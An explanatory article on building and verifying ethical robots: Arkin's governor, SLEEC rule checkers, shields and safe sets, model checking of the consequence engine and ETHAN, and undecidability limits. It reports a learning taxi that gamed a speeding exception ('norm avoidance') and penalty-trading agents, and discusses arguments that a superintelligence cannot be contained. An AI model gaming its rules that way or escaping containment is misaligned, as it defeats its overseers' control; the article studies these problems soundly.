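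They tried the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack. In another, an enemy convoy has stopped near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi, and the rules of engagement require the drone to attack convoys. The governor starts with the most effective weapon, a 500-pound bomb, and rejects every release position that would damage either building. It chooses a position from which the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

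The drone also carries missiles. In the simulation's made-up figures, a missile endangers civilians within 20 feet and the bomb within 2,000. But the governor checks a less effective weapon only if the harm from the current one is unacceptable, so it never checks the missiles. It favours the bomb because the bomb has a 90% chance of destroying the convoy, compared with 20% for a missile. Someone who reads the laws of war as requiring the least harmful adequate weapon would still want a different search. A proof that the governor follows its procedure can't show which reading is right.

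Ronald Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he had received little or no feedback from the US Defense Department, and Hyman could not say whether the department would use the design. Arkin later adapted the design for healthcare. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, the newer governor monitors conversations between caregivers and patients with Parkinson's disease. These patients often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers miss cues and may come to treat them worse. If the governor detects a problem, such as raised voices, it intervenes with a remark or a gesture.

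In a later military paper, *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (2022), Brutzman, Blais and colleagues plan the replacement for a blocked action in advance. They write a mission as a flow chart of goals. Each goal has one exit for success, one for final failure, and one for when the robot is about to violate a constraint. The third exit might lead to a consultation with a human commander. Before the mission, a reasoning program can prove that no path through the chart violates a constraint, provided the robot recognises violations before they happen.

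Replacement matters because a checker that can only block actions can't guarantee the obligation condition. If the planner never proposes bringing a patient her eight o'clock painkiller, blocking other actions won't get it to her. The checker also has to be able to start actions, as the Parkinson's governor does. Similarly, a robot with a "consequence engine" simulates what will happen and, if someone would be in danger, leaves its task to protect them.

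### Rules with "unless" clauses

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a checker that can start actions. They call it SLEEC@run.time, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules that it enforces. Each rule has a default and, optionally, a series of exceptions:

- IF C₀ THEN O₀
- UNLESS C₁ IN WHICH CASE O₁
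- UNLESS C₂ IN WHICH CASE O₂

Each C is a condition and each O is an obligation. The checker goes down the list until it reaches a false condition, then enforces the obligation on the line above. For example, if C₀ and C₁ are true and C₂ is false, it enforces O₁. An exception therefore applies only if its own condition and all the conditions before it are true.

Their example is a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes to keep to a diet and an exercise programme in a rehabilitation centre. One of its rules for training sessions is:

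- IF the patient is not exercising, THEN show the next exercise after one minute;
- UNLESS she did fewer repetitions than expected, IN WHICH CASE encourage her;
- UNLESS the robot has already encouraged her, IN WHICH CASE ask her on the screen how she wants to continue;
- UNLESS the exercises have caused her physical problems, IN WHICH CASE tell her the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

Suppose a patient stops after six of her ten repetitions because her knee hurts. She isn't exercising and has done fewer repetitions than expected, so the first and second conditions are true. The third is false because the robot has not yet encouraged her, so the checker enforces the obligation on the second line, and the robot encourages her to continue. If she still doesn't exercise, the third and fourth conditions are true, so the robot suspends the session and calls the nurse.

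The order of the clauses matters a great deal here:

| Fewer repetitions than expected? | Already encouraged? | Physical problems? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes | Shows the next exercise after a minute |
| Yes | No | Yes | Encourages her |
| Yes | Yes | No | Asks her how she wants to continue |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspends the session and alerts the nurse |

In the first row, a patient finishes all her repetitions, hurts herself on the last one, and gets another exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not interrupt sessions needlessly. They say the robot's ordinary software should deal with severe physical problems. Proofs about the rules therefore do not cover those cases.

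A monitor turns sensor readings into conditions, such as "the patient is not exercising". Whenever a condition changes, the checker runs one step of a formal model of the rules, which gives a list of obligations. Another component translates these into tasks, which the robot carries out instead of what it had planned. Engineers can upload new rules while the robot is running.

Unlike Arkin's governor, which examines proposed actions, this checker responds to situations. The robot therefore carries out a harmful action if the planner proposes it in a situation that triggers no rule. De Sanctis and colleagues call a state "ethics-respectful" if it triggers no rule, and they say this assumes a complete set of rules.

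### The nine rules and the tests

The robot has nine rules altogether:

- Three cover the start of a session. The robot greets the patient in her own language and begins, closing the door first if she cares about privacy. If the room is too warm, it should ask whether the door can stay open, and call the nurse if she refuses.
- Two cover training. One is the rule above. Under the other, the robot encourages a patient who complains of tiredness, unless she prefers to exercise in silence.
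- Two cover mealtimes. The robot reminds patients to eat, wakes them gently if necessary, and delivers their meals, with some approved alternatives to the planned food.
- Two apply at any time. The robot shares a patient's data only with authorised people and with her consent. It refuses food between meals, but gives a patient with low blood sugar an approved snack and informs the nurse.

The first rule seems to contain a mistake. Its last two exceptions are "unless the room is too warm", in which case the robot asks to keep the door open, and "unless permission was not asked", in which case it does nothing. Suppose a patient who values her privacy is ready to start in a hot room, and the robot hasn't asked her about the door yet. Every condition is then true, so the last exception applies and the robot does nothing. It can ask only if it has already asked, so the session never starts. The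 last exception was probably meant to say "already asked".

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the checker on 750 randomly generated situations, and it produced the expected obligations every time. They worked out the expected obligations from the checker's own rules, so the tests are good evidence that the checker follows those rules but can't reveal mistakes in them. They looked for such mistakes by interviewing four academics who had published on rules of this kind, and the academics suggested several changes. The researchers did not interview patients or nurses, who might have noticed different problems.

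The tests used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with simulated perception and actions. The delay between a change in the situation and the robot receiving its obligation averaged 76.1 milliseconds and never exceeded 104. The program that tracks the conditions and requests each evaluation of the rules accounted for an average of 43.6 milliseconds of this, while the evaluation itself took only 1.68 milliseconds. In further tests with up to 1,200 clauses, the evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, which should not matter for a robot with nine rules.

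There is much less evidence from the humanoid robot. When De Sanctis and colleagues demonstrated the training rule on it, the robot performed the right actions, but they reported no measurements. This prototype doesn't yet handle time limits, so it can't enforce the one-minute rest in its own rule. They also acknowledge that their rules may miss ethically relevant situations.

### Discouraging an action and removing it

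Many robots learn what to do by reinforcement learning. The robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns as much reward as possible over time. An obvious way to discourage ethical violations is to subtract from the reward when they occur.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points for a delivery and loses 1 point for each minute it takes. At night it must not cross a ward where patients are asleep, and the penalty for doing so is 10 points. The detour takes 15 extra minutes. Leaving aside the minutes common to both routes, crossing the ward earns 90 points and the detour earns 85, so the robot learns to cross the ward. If the penalty is raised to 20, crossing earns 80 and the robot learns to take the detour. If building work lengthens the detour to 25 extra minutes, the detour earns 75, and a robot trained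 under these conditions will cross the ward again.

A penalty would solve this if it were larger than anything the robot could gain, which is possible only if rewards have an upper limit, as Alcaraz (2026) points out in the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation doesn't work, because it would raise a negative reward to zero and a second violation would bring no further penalty. Brutzman and colleagues also warn that a robot driven by rewards may put its mission above ethical behaviour.

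The alternative is to remove forbidden actions from the policy's options. A program that does this is often called a shield, or a normative supervisor if it works from a code of norms. In a design by Emery Neufeld and co-workers that Alcaraz describes, the supervisor works out which actions are legal in the current situation and passes only those to the learning agent. The delivery robot then can't select the route through the ward, however long the detour is. This part of the guarantee holds even if the robot's learned policy is opaque or badly trained.

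Alcaraz's own agent uses a method between these two. It learns two separate estimates for each action: the reward it can expect and the number of violations it can expect. It first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest reward. In one example, an autonomous taxi has a customer waiting by a road where stopping is forbidden, with a parking spot nearby:

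| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the parking spot at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. Raising the reward for stopping to a million would make no difference, because the agent compares rewards only among the actions that pass the first step. However, the agent learns its estimates by trial and error, and Alcaraz says the method provides no formal guarantees. If the agent wrongly estimates that stopping involves no violation, it will stop.

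The experiments also exposed a problem that a shield would not fix. In a simulated town, the taxi was allowed to exceed the speed limit if it was running late with a passenger, which could happen only in the evening. When waiting without a passenger was not penalised, the taxi learned to wait until evening before collecting its customer, so that it could speed. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Every action was permitted, so a proof of the permissible-only condition would have succeeded. Alcaraz's remedy is to have the agent also track whether its own choices made the exception apply, and to count the resulting behaviour against it.

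### Dead ends

Alcaraz mentions another weakness of Neufeld's supervisor. A legal action can lead to a situation where a violation is unavoidable, and a checker that looks at one action at a time will approve each step leading there.

A hypothetical hospital robot can be in four states. At the Station, it can wait, take the Corridor or enter the Passage. From the Corridor, it can return to the Station. The Passage is too narrow to turn round in, and the robot must not stop there because it is a fire exit. The robot therefore has to drive on through a treatment room at the far end, which leads back to the Station. If an examination has begun by the time it arrives, the robot is stuck at the Door, because going in would violate the patient's privacy and stopping would block the fire exit.

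| State | Permitted actions | Where they can lead |
|---|---|---|
| Station | Wait | Station |
| | Take the wide corridor | Corridor |
| | Enter the passage | Passage |
| Corridor | Return | Station |
| Passage | Drive on | Station or Door |
| Door | None | – |

Entering the Passage breaks no rule, so a one-step checker allows it, but the robot doesn't control what happens next. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes controllable actions, which an agent chooses, from uncontrollable ones, which come from its environment. Entering the Passage is controllable, while the start of the examination is uncontrollable because the doctor decides it.

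To avoid dead ends, engineers can compute the set of states from which the robot can always go on complying, whatever the environment does. They start with all the states and repeatedly remove those from which the robot can't be sure of staying in the set. Writing S for the set of all states and Wₙ for the set after n rounds:

W₀ = S

Wₙ₊₁ = { s ∈ Wₙ : in s, some permitted action can lead only to states in Wₙ }

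They stop when a round removes nothing. In the example:

1. W₀ contains all four states.
2. The Door has no permitted action, so the first round removes it. The Passage stays for now, because both states it can lead to were in W₀. W₁ is {Station, Corridor, Passage}.
3. The only permitted action in the Passage can lead to the Door, which is no longer in the set, so the second round removes the Passage. W₂ is {Station, Corridor}.
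4. The robot can wait at the Station, and it can return there from the Corridor. The third round removes nothing, so {Station, Corridor} is the safe set.

The shield now allows an action only if the code permits it and every state it could lead to is in the safe set. At the Station, the shield blocks "enter the passage", though no rule in the code forbids it. If the robot starts in the safe set, it always has a permitted action that keeps it there, so it never has to violate the code. If the number of states is finite, the computation of the safe set always ends, because every round except the last removes at least one state.

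This guarantee is much stronger than one from a one-step checker, but it depends more heavily on the world model. The engineers have to list everything the environment might do. If they forget that cleaners sometimes lock the wide corridor behind the robot, the robot can get stuck in a state the engineers computed to be safe. The number of possible states also doubles with each yes-or-no fact in the model. Thirty such facts give more than a billion states, so engineers usually have to simplify the model.

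The method can also be too cautious, because it ignores probabilities. The shield bans the Passage even if examinations interrupt only one trip in ten thousand. On a busy ward, where something could always go wrong, the safe set may be empty. Alcaraz's agent, by contrast, weighs probabilities. If one trip in ten ended at the Door and caused one violation, the agent would learn that entering the Passage involves 0.1 expected violations. Its standard version would stay out, since waiting involves none. A more relaxed version, which accepts up to a set number of expected violations above the minimum, would enter if that number were 0.3 and the trip were worthwhile.

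The safe set can also cover duties with deadlines if the states include the time. Suppose the robot must deliver a painkiller by 8:00 and the drive takes five minutes. At 7:56, a robot that hasn't left the Station can no longer arrive in time, so the computation removes that state. The shield then stops the robot from waiting past 7:55. Without a deadline, nothing makes the robot leave. Sifakis says that goals an agent must maintain continuously prevent bad outcomes but don't ensure progress.

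### When no permitted option remains

A robot can still end up at the Door, either because someone switched it on there or because something happened that the model left out. Arkin's governor doesn't have this problem, because it can always withhold fire and its prohibitions take precedence over its obligations. A hospital robot can't always avoid the problem by doing nothing, because stopping may itself violate the code.

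Engineers therefore need a least-bad rule to rank the forbidden options. Suppose that entering the treatment room would violate two rules, on privacy and on hygiene, while stopping in the fire exit would violate one. If the robot minimises the number of violations, it stops. If fire safety ranks above the other two rules, it enters the room. With numerical weights, it stops if the weights for privacy and hygiene add up to more than the weight for fire safety. Alcaraz notes that weights allow many small violations to outweigh a serious one, which the overseers may not want. The choice of rule is part of the ethical code, and the overseers should make it before the robot faces such a decision.

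The ETHAN agent described earlier used a ranking of this kind. Its developers tried it on unmanned aircraft in emergencies, labelling each available plan with any collisions it would cause and any rules of the air it would violate. They assumed that the aircraft's normal behaviour was already ethical, so the ranking was only for exceptional circumstances.

As with ETHAN, the guarantee is then weaker. The robot takes a forbidden action only if every other option on its list is at least as bad, but the planner may have left a better option off the list, such as calling the doctor to the Door.

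The weaker guarantee also doesn't cover how the robot reached a point where every action is a violation. Suppose it has a least-bad rule but no safe set. It enters the Passage, which is permitted, then drives on, which is its only permitted action, and chooses the lesser violation at the Door. It has followed its rule at every step, yet it could have avoided the violation by waiting at the Station.

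Engineers can avoid this by using both methods, with the shield in control inside the safe set and the least-bad rule outside it. They can then prove that a robot which starts in the safe set will never violate the code as long as the world behaves as the model allows. If the robot uses the least-bad rule, either it started outside the safe set, the model is wrong, or the machine has malfunctioned. The robot should report this to its overseers at once so that they can find the cause before it happens again.

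## Proving properties of the robot's choices in advance

A mistake in a run-time checker could let the robot take a forbidden action. Engineers can look for such mistakes before they switch the robot on by trying to prove that its choices will always follow the ethical code. Researchers in Bristol and Liverpool tried this with the consequence engine, which simulates a robot's possible actions before the robot takes one. The Bristol group had already run the engine on real robots, so researchers can compare the proofs with what the robots did.

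### The consequence engine and its trials

The roboticist Alan Winfield and two co-workers published the design in 2014. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes how it works when a robot is heading for a goal and a human is walking towards a hole in the ground. The engine simulates every action open to the robot and scores the result separately for the human and the robot, with 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe by default. Otherwise it must take the action with the lowest score for the human.

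Suppose the human will fall in unless the robot gets in the way:

| Robot's action | Score for the human | Score for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on to the goal | 10 | 0 |
| Block the human's path | 4 | 4 |

The robot normally avoids collisions, but here it blocks the path, because a collision is less bad for the human than a fall.

In the trials, the robot and the "humans" were all small robots called e-pucks. Each "human" headed for the hole but turned away from anything in front of it, so the robot could save it by getting close. The robot never fell in. It saved a lone human every time, but when there were two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The result depended on noise, which human set off first, and whether the robot had time to reach both.

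### Model checking on a grid

Dennis and her co-authors rebuilt the engine in Java to use AJPF, a model checker for agent programs. To keep the number of states finite, they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two humans start along one side. At each step, the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

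The rebuilt engine first selects the actions with the lowest total score for the humans, then narrows these to the ones with the lowest score for the robot. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They couldn't prove that no human ever falls into the hole, because it isn't true. Sometimes the hole lies between the robot and a human, and the robot can't reach the human without falling in itself.

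They did prove a statement about the robot's beliefs. Writing B for "the robot believes that", □ for "always" and h for one of the humans, it is:

□( (B danger(h) ∧ B path(h)) → □¬B fallen(h) )

In other words, if the robot ever believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it will never afterwards believe that they have fallen in. This holds for each of the two humans. (This reading follows the explanation beside the formula, which begins "it is always the case that if". In the published formula, the first □ covers only the part before the arrow, which would make the claim much weaker.)

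The researchers then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. It found that the first human never falls and the second falls with a probability of 0.71875.

These results are consistent because the theorem covers only humans the robot believes it can reach. The robot can't tell that a human is in danger until the human has moved. By then the robot has made its first move, to the far corner, which is the closest it can safely get to its goal in one step. Whenever both humans head for the hole together, the hole is between the robot and the second human, so the robot never believes it has a safe path to that human, and the theorem doesn't cover that human.

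The theorem could even have been false if the robot had been in a better position, able to reach either human but not both. It would then have had to leave one of them at risk while believing that it had a path to that person. Dennis and colleagues had not expected the theorem to hold for both humans, and they attribute the result to how the robot picks its first move.

The grid also gives quite different figures from the trials:

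| | Robot trials | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human avoids the hole | about 58% | 100% |
| Both humans avoid the hole | 9% | about 28% |

The researchers blame the crude grid, which the robot can cross in a single step. The humans also behaved differently in the trials, where they moved steadily towards the hole. The probability of 0.71875 is exact for the grid, but it would be a poor forecast for a real robot.

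### Checking the engine on its own

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without any grid. They gave it four abstract actions and attached to each some combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the human has a collision, the robot falls in the hole, and the robot has a collision. Each outcome can be present or absent, so an action has 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of outcomes, and four actions have 16⁴ = 65,536. The model checker covered all of them and established, among other things, that:

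- if the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action;
- if it selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole, it predicts that every other action will put the human in the hole, put the robot in the hole, or involve the human in a collision.

Proving these properties confirms that the engine has the priorities its developers intended, but not that those priorities are sensible. Under the second property, the robot may go into the hole to spare someone a slight bump. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language can't express exceptions to the order, such as letting a robot come too close to a person to avoid its own destruction.

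The check also allowed each outcome at most once per action, which matters because the engine adds up the scores of all the humans. Suppose the robot has to choose between an action that makes three humans collide (3 × 4 = 12) and one that lets a single human fall into the hole (10). The engine would choose the fall, although the other action puts nobody in the hole. The first property would then be false, even with the engine's code unchanged.

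### Verified choices between plans

The same group had already verified ETHAN, the agent that ranks plans by the principles they would violate. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, give each principle a number, with higher numbers for more serious violations. Like Drechsler and Plump's program, ETHAN compares plans one level at a time, starting with the most serious. In one of their examples, an unmanned aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site:

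| Landing place | Principles at risk |
|---|---|
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The field with people is the worst option because it has a 5. The other two are equal at 4, but only the field with power lines has a 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

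For the proofs, Dennis and colleagues used a case in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules of the air require a right turn, which ETHAN tries, but the other aircraft keeps coming. A planner then offers three more plans: turning left, returning to base and making an emergency landing. The model checker allowed the other aircraft to appear or disappear at any point, so any plan could succeed or fail. For each of the four principles, they proved that if the chosen plan risks violating it, every other untried plan risks a violation at least as serious. The model had 54 states, and each proof took 21 to 25 seconds.

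Even these four properties don't quite establish that ETHAN picks the best plan. If turning left fails, the two remaining plans are returning to base and making an emergency landing, and both risk a collision with an aircraft. The emergency landing is worse because it also risks hitting objects on the ground and breaks the low-flying rule. But an agent that chose it would still satisfy all four properties, because returning to base carries the same most serious risk. ETHAN returned to base, and its developers say that further properties of the same kind can establish that it always takes the most ethical option.

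The general result in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) is that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". It carries out a plan it knows to be unethical only if it has no ethical plan. This knowledge comes from the planner, which labels each plan with the principles at risk. In the earlier prototype, the researchers wrote the planner's output by hand for each scenario. If a planner failed to report the people in a field, ETHAN could land among them without violating the theorem.

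The ranking can also be wrong. In another example, the unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry on towards a manned aircraft. The paper ranks hitting the manned aircraft as the most serious violation, at 4, and ETHAN turns left. But the paper's program listing reverses the ranks, giving 4 to damage to the unmanned aircraft itself and 1 to hitting the manned one. This is probably a slip in preparing the listing. An agent that used the listed ranks with the paper's selection rule would carry on towards the manned aircraft, and a proof that it chose the best plan by its own ranking would still succeed.

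Tests of specific scenarios can catch this sort of error. Dennis and Fisher describe one for an aircraft making an emergency landing, where the possible sites are an empty field, a public road, a field with power lines and a field with people. They used model checking to try every combination of available sites and confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available. If the ranks had been reversed, a test involving the field with people would have failed.

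### A verified robot controller

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, turned the consequence engine into a separate layer for humanoid robots. They argued that people could then examine the layer, and perhaps formally verify it, independently of the rest of the controller. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, carried out this verification. They had learned from the grid that it is hard to extract an accurate model from ethical reasoning embedded in a larger program, so they wrote the reasoning as explicit rules, which software translated into a form that AJPF could check. They describe the result as the first robot controller of its kind with formally verified ethical reasoning.

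The test code was Asimov's laws, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. The layer simulates each task the robot is considering. If every task would let the human get too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the human. The decision module then compares the tasks in pairs, law by law.

In the trials, a second robot again stood in for the human. In one trial, the "human" ordered the robot to go to a dangerous object and then set off towards the same object. The robot ignored the order and intercepted the human, which stopped. Once the human was out of danger, the robot obeyed the order and walked to the object.

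Bremner and colleagues verified one property for each law. If the module chooses one task over another, then:

- **First law:** the chosen task doesn't put the human in significant danger, or the other task would put the human in greater danger.
- **Second law:** if the chosen task leaves the robot further from where the human ordered it to go, the other task would put the human in more danger.
- **Third law:** if the chosen task puts the robot in more danger, the other task would leave it much further from where it was ordered to go, or put the human in much more danger.

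The model had 1,192 states with two tasks, and each proof took less than a minute. The researchers gave up on three tasks after a week. They also tried to prove that the module always chooses some task, but the model checker quickly found a counterexample. The checker had supplied circular comparisons, with task 1 better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1, so no task was best and the module chose none.

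Real distances can't be circular in this way, so the researchers added the assumption that the comparisons aren't either. They could then verify all the properties for three tasks, though the model had 1.7 million states and each proof took about three days. They considered three tasks enough because the planner adds three. In the trials, however, the module chose among five, because the list still included the robot's two original options.

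The proof doesn't depend on what counts as significant danger. In most trials, the human counted as in danger within 1.5 metres of the dangerous object. In one trial the researchers reduced this to 1 metre, and the robot intercepted the human much closer to the object. The model checker used only the results of the comparisons, not the distances, so the same proof would apply if the limit were one centimetre.

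### The best choice and a harmless outcome

Bremner and colleagues accept that in an unpredictable world they "cannot show that an agent always does the right thing", and aim to show that it acts for the right reasons. Their guarantee is about choices, namely that whenever the robot selects an option, it believes no other option is better under its code. A guarantee about outcomes would be that no human is ever harmed. To get from the first guarantee to the second, engineers again need a true world model and a machine that carries out its decisions. The robot must also have at least one harmless option in every situation that can arise.

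If all three premises are true, a robot that ranks harmless options above harmful ones will always choose a harmless option, and nobody will get hurt. On the grid, the last premise was false. The engine applied its priorities correctly, but the second human still fell more than half the time. The engine simulated only one action at a time, so it couldn't predict that going to the far corner would leave it unable to help.

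"Best" also means best by the measures in the code. Winfield's engine scores falls and collisions, but not whether the person minds being stopped. Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Ethics*, asked a moral philosopher about Winfield's robots. The philosopher thought one could claim that such a robot attends to "one kind of moral consideration", namely consequences. This is a much weaker claim than that the robot chooses the right action all things considered.

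An important advantage of the choice guarantee is that it still holds when engineers move the robot to a new building, because they establish it for every combination of inputs. An outcome guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the building is. Dennis and colleagues developed ETHAN partly to provide evidence for certifying unmanned aircraft. Authorities assume that a human pilot would break the rules of the air to save a life, but they can't inspect the pilot's reasoning in advance, as they can ETHAN's. They would presumably still want to know how often such aircraft crash, which a choice guarantee doesn't establish.

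The gap between choice and outcome is smaller when the machine directly controls the thing that matters. Mermet and Simon (2016), in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, criticised the work on the consequence engine for bringing in ethics only when the robot chooses between actions. They proposed proving properties of the states that a system can be in. In their example, a program controls the traffic light on a main road. One rule forbids a green light there while the side road has green or orange, and another requires the main road to have green all the time. The rules conflict, so an ethical rule gives priority to the first. Mermet and Simon combine all this into a property for a theorem prover:

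- if the side road has green or orange, the main road has orange or red;
- otherwise, the main road has green.

A proof of this would be an outcome guarantee about the lights but not about accidents, because drivers sometimes run red lights.

### Recent verification work

*Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) applies model checking to an unmanned aircraft that must get past obstacles at an airport and take off. Ghosh and Smith label actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. For example, the aircraft must not turn right at a certain distance if there is an obstacle there. Software deletes the forbidden steps from the model, and a model checker then runs queries on the remaining paths. With 3 to 40 obstacles, each of six queries took 41 to 116 milliseconds.

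Speed is the study's main result, because the questions are undemanding. Five of the six are only about whether a certain kind of path exists. The first is EF(take-off), where E means "on at least one path" and F means "eventually". The answer could be yes even if the aircraft hit something on every other path. A guarantee needs A, "on every path", and G, "at every moment", as in AG(no collision). The only question of this form is whether the aircraft never reaches a distance of 250, which has little to do with ethics.

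Ghosh and Smith removed the forbidden steps before the search began, so a proof of AG(no collision) would show only that the remaining steps are safe. Engineers would still have to show that the aircraft's controller takes only those steps. The method is more useful for finding a permitted route to take-off. Drechsler and Plump describe a 2026 follow-up in which Ghosh and Smith allow for changing surroundings and several agents.

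Other researchers are trying to bring the verified model closer to the program the robot runs. In *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems*, Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) write rules with "unless" clauses, like those of the robot in the diabetes centre, as a formal model that engineers can analyse beforehand and then execute on the robot. This avoids one translation, and with it the kind of mismatch that arose between the e-pucks and the grid. The model also covers delayed responses and rules that are suspended until something happens.

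*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) presents two algorithms for agents that learn by reinforcement. One checks whether an agent has the right obligations, and the other changes the agent's policy to meet them.

All of these methods work only if someone can specify the decision component's correct behaviour. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a system in which a language model directs drones. The paper notes that there is no formal specification of a correct answer to a plain-language request, so the system's developers want to verify the checks between the model and the drone instead.

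Engineers can guarantee outcomes for parts of a machine if they state their assumptions about the environment. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, lists these assumptions next to each guarantee. For the component that carries out a drone's movements, one assumption is that the crosswind is at most 5. If it rises to 6, the guarantee no longer applies, though the drone may fly on without any sign of trouble. Bremner and colleagues mention turning the assumptions behind a proof into a monitor that runs on the robot, so that the robot can react, for instance by landing, as soon as it leaves the conditions the proof covers.

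## What computation rules out

The proofs about ETHAN and the consequence engine each cover one program. A regulator might prefer a general test, but no test can correctly determine, for every robot's software, whether the robot could ever break its ethical code. This theorem does not establish the much stronger conclusion, drawn by some researchers, that nobody can guarantee ethical behaviour in robots.

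### The halting problem

Some programs eventually stop and others run forever. The halting problem is to work out, for any program and input, which will happen. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable.

To prove that no program can solve the halting problem, suppose that somebody has written one that does, called Predictor. A programmer could use it to build another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and runs Predictor to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. Contrary then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary is run on its own text, it loops forever if Predictor's answer is that it will stop, and stops if the answer is that it will loop forever. Predictor is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

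In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every yes-or-no question about what programs compute, except questions with the same answer for all programs. Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text. For example, a computer can easily check whether a program is under a hundred lines long.

Whether a robot will ever do something forbidden depends on what its program does. To show that this is undecidable too, take giving an overdose as the forbidden act:

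1. Choose any program T and any input I.
2. Write a robot program R with two instructions. The first is to run T on I, without moving anything. The second is to give the patient an overdose.
3. If T stops, the robot reaches the second instruction and gives the overdose. If T never stops, the robot never gives it.
4. Submit R to the general test for ethical programs. If the result is "unethical", T stops on I. If the result is "ethical", T runs forever.
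5. The test would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

R could run T one step at a time between its ordinary tasks, and give the overdose only if T stops. R would then not neglect its duties even if T never stopped, so it would not be unethical in both cases.

### Two versions of the argument

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) turned the argument into a trolley problem in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. A villain who claims to have reformed has written the software for a railway switch. A robot guard has the source code and must release her if the software will never send a trolley towards workers on a closed track, and detain her otherwise. The robot has all the information that determines the one right choice, but no program can choose correctly for all the software she might have written.

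The robot could simulate the software on one possible input after another. This search will eventually find an input that endangers the workers if the software is malicious, but it never ends if the software is harmless, so an innocent engineer stays in custody.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the argument to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They define containment as a control program that blocks the machine's program if it would harm humans and allows it otherwise. They assume that the machine can run any program, so the control program would have to solve the halting problem. They conclude that containment is impossible, and that people will at best have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful.

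### Particular programs

The theorem rules out a test that works for all programs, but engineers usually want to know about one program, which they wrote themselves. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply to Alfonseca and colleagues. Its example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone can predict what that program will do. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

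Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a superintelligence could not belong to such a class. To help with epidemics or poverty, it would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. CSER answers that engineers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either. It adds that complex programs may still be very hard to predict in practice.

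Engineers may not need to restrict the whole program. In the argument above, R can give the overdose because nothing checks its second instruction before the pump carries it out. If the builders add a run-time gate that blocks any dose above the prescribed limit, R gives no overdose whether or not T stops, so nobody has to determine whether T stops. This works for overdoses because the gate only has to compare two numbers, whereas a gate that blocked all harm to humans would have to predict the consequences of each action.

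*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) restates the argument for current AI, claiming that any formal AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable ways. The same reply applies, because engineers can prove some properties of a system, such as that all its commands pass through the gate, even if others are undecidable.

### Checkers that reject some good programs

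Like a prover, a checker is sound if it never approves a bad program and complete if it approves every good one. The halting problem rules out a checker that is sound and complete and always gives an answer, but not a sound checker that always answers but sometimes rejects good programs.

A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. A better one could approve a ward robot's program only if every command to the pump goes through the gate. A computer can check this condition because it concerns only the program's text. If an engineer has left an old, ungated pump command in a part of the program that never runs, the checker rejects the program even though it is harmless. The engineer then deletes the command and resubmits the program, which takes a few minutes.

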